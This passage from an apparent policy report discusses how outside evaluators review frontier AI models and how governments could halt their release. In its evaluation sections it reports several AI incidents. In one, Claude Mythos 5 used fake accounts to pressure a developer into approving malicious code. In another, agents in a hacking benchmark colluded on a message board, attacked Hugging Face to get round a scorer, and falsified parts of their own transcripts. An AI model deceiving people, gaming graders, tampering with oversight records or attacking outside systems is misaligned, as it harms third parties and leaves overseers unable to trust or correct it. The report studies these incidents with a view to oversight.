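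AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The result also partly fills a gap in OpenAI's published evidence, which did not include an attack on a whole network. But the task was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability but doesn't show how much help an ordinary customer could get. AISI published the report three months after Astra's release, too late for the public to use it in judging the decision to release it.

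A success in such a test proves more than a failure, because a single takeover shows that the model can do it. If a model fails ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). That rate would be high enough for an attacker who can make a few dozen attempts.

It helps to have several testers with different tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a company's attempts to measure how well Astra finds unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges, the top category, so the test can still measure further progress. But both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are an unreliable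 guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

Tests of how a model behaves are harder to interpret than tests of what it can do. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI and Anthropic agreed that newer models behaved better, but disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models detecting that they were being tested. Repeating the same test can't settle the question. Outside testers can also cause incidents, as this case shows, so they need to isolate models as carefully as the companies do.

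### Reviewing a safety argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues much as a safety case does. On misalignment, it claims that Anthropic's models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that the known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It then argues that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of these claims were wrong.

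Three METR staff members assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

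If the risk is low only because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the next model could make it high even if Anthropic is just as careful as before. The review's conclusion applies only to the models of July 2026, so the review has to be repeated whenever capabilities improve.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. With that access, they could find a weak step in the argument but not a false number in the data. METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

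*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, which gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up research. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence may have been accurate, but only someone who had also read the private version could tell how close the estimate was to two.

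A review can also make a company improve its argument. In May, METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of an earlier Anthropic report, explained how they differed, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as discussed. Such revisions are useful as long as the original criticism stays public. Otherwise readers would see only a good argument and an approving reviewer, and would not learn what the company had first considered good enough.

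### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake and started looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them set up a message board on a shared internal system. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

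These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July, spent six days at its offices over the next three weeks, and published on 26 August. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

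The investigation changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder had reported OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them properly, and they wanted to get round that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack even though they knew that attacking another company was outside their task.

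Hiding the answers better might be enough to prevent another attack if the agents had only wanted the answers, but an agent that wants to defeat the grading also has a reason to interfere with the records people use to supervise it. The investigators found that agents had researched ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those examined. The falsifications all looked like small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but the same techniques could mislead a human investigator.

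The outside investigators found a way to check how much of the relevant material OpenAI had given them. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger one. The investigators then took 100 random posts from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. This is a good check because it doesn't depend on the company's word, and other evaluators could copy it.

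The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board, but couldn't rule it out, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator powers over the system that held it. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, an internal research prototype. OpenAI (2026) said it had encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. That is sensible for security, but it prevented anyone from testing what the model would do in slightly different circumstances.

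The transcripts were also hard to review because many were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to search and summarise them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. A second analysis by another company's model would be an obvious safeguard next time.

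### Who controls the evaluation?

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. These did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The unanswered questions mattered most for deciding whether it was safe to resume training. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

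OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. But METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The two outside opinions cover different parts of the incident, and together they don't amount to an independent account of the whole.

A company can also control what evaluators publish. METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms vary:

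| METR's work | The company's power over the text | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it | The need for approval |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | OpenAI could remove non-public information, but not the scope and main terms | Nothing important to the conclusions was missing, except where marked |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | Anthropic could block publication or remove any part | No removals, and only minor changes |
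| Study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November | Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR (2026) stated the terms of the Sol test at the top of its post, and has done the same elsewhere, so readers at least know how much a company could influence what they are reading.

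Anthropic had the most power over the October review but removed nothing from it. It removed far more in November, under terms that looked better for METR. The likely reason is that METR had learned more by then. An evaluator who has seen internal research data, and not just a report, may be unable to explain a conclusion without revealing some of that data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it, but they cannot see it.

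METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, which makes money less of a problem, though it did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000. Its need for future access is a bigger problem. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement when drafting and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing the worry, but an air accident investigator wouldn't have to worry about whether an airline would allow another visit.

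SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay notes that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

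The critics are right that METR lacks the independence of a regulator, but its work still seems useful as a check, because it has published criticism that a captured evaluator would probably have withheld. METR wrote that Anthropic's report was far from adequate when Anthropic could have blocked the review. A few days before Anthropic went public, METR also said that the company might have passed its own warning threshold.

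### Access like an employee's

Companies have promised to improve these terms. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the July failures (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of OpenAI's employees. Dario Amodei made a similar commitment for Anthropic that month and compared the arrangement to banking, where some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.

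Anthropic has since carried out at least part of its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

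OpenAI's progress is harder to follow. The safety researchers it had dismissed were still asking for this access on 8 October. An internal memo supported them but did not give anyone access to training logs. OpenAI could clear this up by announcing who has access, when that access began and what they may publish.

Ongoing access can help even before an evaluator has read anything, because having to hand over records can make a company check them more carefully. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It had missed a set of transcripts, and noticed them only in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth case, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million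 transcripts and found no others as serious.

An embedded evaluator may lose some independence by working alongside the same people every day. Companies could limit this by rotating the evaluators and using more than one organisation. Six people also can't watch everything that thousands of employees and far more AI agents are doing, so they need to be free to choose what to look at. With access to the company's offices and systems, they can discover things that nobody thought to include in a list of seven questions.

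### Graded audits

Evaluations are hard to compare when "independent review" may mean six people with months of access or three people reading a document. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded a non-profit to promote AI auditing, and his colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The first level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the fourth, auditors continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

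The scale would make it harder for a company to present a brief review as a full audit. METR's October review would rank near the bottom, since it took Anthropic's evidence as given. The Hugging Face investigation was more thorough on its seven questions, because it tested whether the records were complete, but it covered only a small part of OpenAI's work. None of METR's reviews in 2026 came near the top level, where reviewers would have to assume that a company might forge the records.

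METR has also tried comparing companies over the same period. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside them. A fixed window makes it harder for a company to choose a moment when its models look good. The Decoder reported that METR has also proposed that companies log every case of misbehaviour by their agents, and that independent researchers investigate the worst cases or at least review the investigations. Regular logs would help to show whether an incident belongs to a pattern, which the August investigation could not address.

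Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, has warned against expecting too much of outside evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". A financial auditor can check accounts against agreed rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to disprove. Cotra wanted more of the evidence made public so that researchers can debate it and develop standards. Anthropic's redactions in November made that harder.

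Her objection applies to some audits much more than others. No auditor can yet certify that a model is aligned, but one with access to the logs could certify that monitors covered every training run in October, or that staff answered each high-priority alert within OpenAI's 30-minute limit. An auditor who had tested OpenAI's automatic shutdown before it failed in September might have found the fault without a theory of how models form their goals.

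### Advise, certify or veto?

An evaluator who only advises can be candid about uncertainty. METR could tell Anthropic that it agreed with a conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate, while a certificate could have conveyed only one of those judgments. But a company can ignore advice. Advice has more force if the evaluator can publish it without permission, and if the company must answer it in writing before going ahead, as OpenAI's training teams must answer an internal dissent report.

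Certificates are suitable for narrow facts about a specific period, such as how a company responded to alerts in a given month. A general certificate of safety would be dangerous at present, because customers and politicians would remember the word "safe" and forget that it applied to earlier models. A company that chooses or pays its certifier can also look for a lenient one.

The case for giving outside evaluators a veto is that every other arrangement leaves the final decision to people who gain from going ahead. An evaluator who could stop a launch would also find it easier to get the records it asked for. But an evaluator's veto would have the same drawback as a board's binding veto, and the evaluator would be relying on tests that can't yet show whether a model behaves well because of its training or because it recognizes the test. If the company appointed the evaluator, it would also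 have a strong incentive to choose one that would never use the veto.

A limited power would avoid most of these problems. An embedded evaluator could be allowed to delay a launch or a training run for a few days if the company had withheld records or hadn't answered a serious finding. The dispute would then go to the board's safety committee. The evaluator would have to prove only that the company had not yet shown its evidence, not that the model was dangerous. Outsiders with access can already judge that well. If anyone holds a permanent veto, it should be a body that the company cannot choose or dismiss.

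## When can a government stop a release?

A government could hold a veto that a company can't take away. In December 2026, no American law allowed officials to refuse a frontier model's release simply because they thought it too dangerous. But in June, the US government had used export law to get two of Anthropic's models taken offline. The European Commission has had a more direct power since August.

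Stopping a release is the most forceful of several things a government can do. The table lists these options, starting with the mildest, as they stood in December 2026.

| Power | US federal government | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a published safety framework | No | Yes, under a state law, SB 53 | Partly: the AI Act requires companies to manage risks, and those that sign a code of practice write a framework for the regulator |
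| Require notice of incidents | No general duty | Yes, under SB 53 | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Test before release | Only if the company agrees, under an executive order | No | The Commission can demand access to a model, but the company needn't wait for the results |
| Delay a release | By asking, or by requiring an export licence | Only through a court | By restricting the model's availability under the AI Act |
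| Forbid a release | Only to foreign nationals, under export law | Only through a court | By the same restriction, without an end date |
| Order withdrawal | Only from foreign nationals, under export law | Only through a court | Yes, with fines for a company that refuses |

Even an order to withdraw works only while the company hosts the model itself, because nobody can recall open weights.

### A voluntary review before release

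President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed signing a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's lead in technology, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Lawfare, a site on national security law, reported that phone calls from technology leaders, including the White House's former AI adviser David Sacks, had helped to stop the earlier signing. By June the White House had cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

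Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes an order that requires agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A company can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it even to trusted partners, and officials help choose those partners. Because the test is about hacking, a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology might never count as covered.

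The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The legal forum Just Security argued that the president could not have created a licensing system through it anyway, because the order invokes no statute and courts would quickly block compulsory permits without one. President Biden's 2023 order did rely on a statute, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report their safety tests, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

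*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, found more value in the order than its critics did. To work, compulsory review would need a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and agencies now have to build one.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the government used its statutory power over exports to restrict two models that Anthropic had launched three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the bureau cited national security. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier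 models* (2026) reported that the ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

An export order can apply inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Anthropic could not easily sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

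Anthropic could in practice obey the government's order only by withdrawing the models, though the order did not require a general withdrawal. A company that had already checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need such checks. If they introduce them, the next order of this kind may block much less access.

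Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions in a letter of 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. "Alignment" could mean a technical repair, a promise about customers or a political understanding. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

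Without that explanation, outsiders can't judge whether the order made people safer, and other developers can't learn from anything Anthropic may have repaired. The ban may also have hindered safety work while it lasted, because it cut off access to the models for Anthropic's foreign researchers.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran later proposed a law requiring companies to be able to shut their models down. In *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, published by Lieu's office, they said the models' hacking abilities justified action but described the export law as an awkward tool for it. One difficulty is that a customer who types questions into a hosted model never receives the weights, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported. Anthropic complied, which left that question open. A company that wanted to contest such a decision would have few ways to do so, because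 Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual court review of government agencies.

### Licensing in practice

Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of trusted organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such vetting permanent but complied because it thought cooperation was the best route to a wider release.

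The government had only made a request this time, but several observers concluded that the difference between a request and an order no longer mattered. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that people had wondered since 12 June whether Anthropic was getting special treatment, and that OpenAI's delay settled the question. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary programme as an involuntary system of advance approval. Lawfare had identified this danger when Trump signed the order, and in October it published an analysis calling the result a de facto licensing system.

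Their argument is convincing for June. A licence is permission a company must get before it acts. After 12 June, every frontier company knew that the Commerce Department could get a product taken offline three days after launch, so a request to limit a release was hard to refuse.

The comparison to licensing also makes the government's process sound more orderly than it is. An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a deadline, and a written refusal that the applicant can challenge. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The administration reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary reviews in early August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing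 to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company can now decline a review without consequences.

The White House has been more open about a separate accord, which Trump signed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September. The companies have since agreed to deadlines for carrying it out (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

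The accord is voluntary, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that it has no penalties for missing a deadline. It also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December, release a model in January and receive the audit in June.

### What the states can do

California's SB 53 relies on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. The state can't reject the report or delay the release to review it.

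Developers must tell California's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face break-in did not. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether OpenAI's agents met those conditions.

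The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is about what OpenAI took in every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A company would probably worry more about the bad publicity.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court can order a company to change its conduct, so a lawsuit could restrict a model. But California sued four months after the attack and more than two months after OpenAI released Astra. The lawsuit is more likely to influence later releases, because a company that expects to be sued over foreseeable harm has a reason to fix its safeguards before launch.

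New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

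Congress could still override these laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the federal draft that threatens SB 53 might also override the other two. *Congress moves at tech pace* found that the sponsor's summary of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, names all three. The sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has since revised the bill so that stronger state laws would stay in force.

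### What Brussels can do

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These companies must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

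The Code comes close to imposing a duty to stop. A signatory must decide in advance what level of each risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must act, for instance by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. But the company both writes and applies the criteria, a weakness shared by OpenAI's promise to halt at its Critical threshold.

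EU officials can read a company's reasoning and reject it. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on sale. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Act uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

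In December 2026, the EU's AI Office had the clearest legal power in the West to take a dangerous frontier model off the market. That power has two large gaps. The office doesn't approve models in advance, so it may not start reviewing a model until the day it launches. Its power also covers only the European market, so a company could keep a model out of Europe and sell it everywhere else.

Before August, the Commission had to rely on voluntary cooperation from companies. Anthropic began offering Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, but the Commission did not confirm an agreement to access it until 1 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

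### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give the American government this kind of power. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
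| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary |
| At what moment | When a dangerous model calls for intervention | Before every release of an advanced model | Before internal or external deployment |
| On what evidence | Assessments by independent verification organisations | Assessments by independent verification organisations | Tests by government evaluators working inside the company |
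| If the government does nothing | The release goes ahead | The release waits | The model must still meet federal safety standards |

The last row may matter most in practice. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to notice a danger and act on it. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the version introduced in July would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, internal use or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would generally last up to 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it. Under the MONITOR Act, a company would have to persuade officials first and would bear the burden of any delay in their decision.

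The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is still a discussion draft, and Maloy is its only Republican backer.

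Unless Congress wrote a special appeal procedure, a company could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's legal powers. That is much better than what Anthropic had in June. But a lawsuit can easily outlast the useful life of a frontier model, so an order that expires would often help a company more. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a good time limit, because the Secretary would have to decide every 90 days that the danger justified another order. A refusal under the MONITOR Act would need a similar limit, or at least a deadline for a decision and written reasons.

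### Can officials judge a model in time?

Critics doubt that governments have the staff for this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal to make CAISI test every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could launch if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up. A government could therefore weaken oversight by cutting CAISI's budget.

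*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out a similar problem in the July bill, which creates the official responsible for carrying it out, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line among the definitions. That official would have to set up all the required rules and mechanisms within 180 days.

These are good reasons to fund a competent agency before relying on one, but they don't show that such an agency is impossible. The institute counted roughly five frontier laboratories and suggested that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Britain's AI Security Institute already runs hacking tests that are hard enough to check a company's own rating. Officials don't need to know more about a model than its makers do if the makers have to prove their case.

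A deadline is reasonable, but the framework is wrong about what should happen when the deadline passes. If the company supplied everything on time, it should be able to launch. If it withheld test results or gave the testers a weaker version of the model, the countdown should pause.

RANE, a risk analysis firm, argues that limits on releases threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. But a 30-day review need not add much delay if officials test the model while the company does its own tests. OpenAI took 27 days from its first public warning about Astra to the first release. A review would add far more delay if it began only after the company had finished its tests.

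Officials can act very quickly in an emergency, as they did with Anthropic, but legislation is much slower. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. In 2026, models took about eight months to go from first beating the British institute's small, weakly defended network to beating its hardest one. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with access for evaluators and incident reports, which don't depend on finished safety standards.

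### Secret rules and political pressure

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because companies could train for a published hacking test and attackers could try its methods. The administration's secrecy goes well beyond the tests. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objected that it was classifying how the voluntary system works, even though most laboratory staff lack security clearance and have a right to know. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, what standard they use, how long they may take and what they decided.

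Without published rules, it is hard to tell a security decision from a political one. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer suspected that the June order had little to do with the model. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for almost a year over the limits Anthropic wanted on military uses of Claude, and had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Transformer called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

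The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that officials were not only punishing Anthropic. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, has a broader fear. It argues that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. The first conditions might serve the public, and later ones might concern what a model is allowed to say. The request to OpenAI doesn't rule this out, because an administration could do it to every company equally.

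Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe deployments. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes its request for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process is the best reply to the fear that officials would misuse the power, because in 2026 the administration already had power under export law and used it without published reasons or much chance of appeal. A statute could limit officials to listed dangers and require them to give their evidence to a judge, in private if necessary.

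None of the three bills fully solves the problem, since each would give the power to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary at any time. It would help if only CAISI's technical staff could start a case, and if any decision by the Secretary to overrule them had to be published.

### Models that never leave the company

A government that acts only at release will miss a model that a company uses internally for months. The review under the June order and approval under the MONITOR Act are both tied to release. Neither would have covered the research prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to sell it.

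California's SB 53 covers a little of this. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries that a dangerous model exists, but they can't order the company to stop using it, and three months is a long gap between reports when a model works day and night. Speakers at an event that LawAI, a legal research institute, held after the summer's break-ins wanted more oversight. Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's managing director for US policy, called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for compulsory incident reports, power to investigate and greater visibility into internal deployment.

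Both the July FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would let the government act before release. *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, summarises the July bill's definition of a critical safety incident as including loss of control, without mentioning injury, so the definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE AI Act is more intrusive because it would place evaluators inside the company before staff began using a new model, but it is the only one of the three plans that would routinely let officials see a model before any internal use.

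Research results are harder for a government to control than models. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to withhold the methods behind their cryptographic findings. If they had chosen to publish, officials would have struggled to stop them, because American courts applying the First Amendment very rarely let the government forbid publication in advance. A federal appeals panel ruled against export controls on encryption code on these grounds in 1999, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision. Officials might still win if they could show that publishing a particular attack would cause immediate and serious harm, but they would have to persuade a judge before the companies published it.

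## What is gained and lost by waiting?

Pausing a release is worthwhile only if something changes during the delay that makes people safer. The company might strengthen its safeguards, for example, or software makers might fix flaws that the model could exploit. Meanwhile, people go without the model's benefits, and a rival may release something similar anyway.

### A sum for one developer

Suppose a company has a finished model and no competitors (the numbers here are invented). If it releases the model now, there is a 2% chance of a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. Four more weeks of work on safeguards would cut that chance to 1%. Once released, the model would bring 2 units of benefit a week.

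Waiting four weeks lowers the expected harm, which is the chance of the disaster multiplied by its size, from 20 units to 10. That reduction is larger than the 8 units of benefits lost to the delay, so the company should wait. If another four weeks would halve the risk again, to 0.5%, expected harm would fall by only 5 more units, while another 8 units of benefits would be lost, so the company should release the model after the first four weeks.

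Now suppose there is an even chance that a rival releases a model with the same ability regardless. If the rival does, the disaster is as likely as it was before, and the company's wait has prevented nothing. The expected gain from waiting falls to 5 units while the cost stays at 8, so waiting no longer pays. In general, waiting pays if

(1 − *q*) × *d* × *H* > *b* × *t*

where *q* is the chance that a rival releases the ability anyway, *d* is the fall in risk, *H* is the harm, *b* is the weekly benefit and *t* is the number of weeks. With these numbers, the company should wait only if *q* is below 20%.

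The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the rival releases its model, the public can use that one instead, so the public loses only about 4 units on average by waiting. That is less than the 5 units it gains, so waiting is still worth it for the public. The company loses its own sales whether or not the rival releases its model.

### What is missing from the sum

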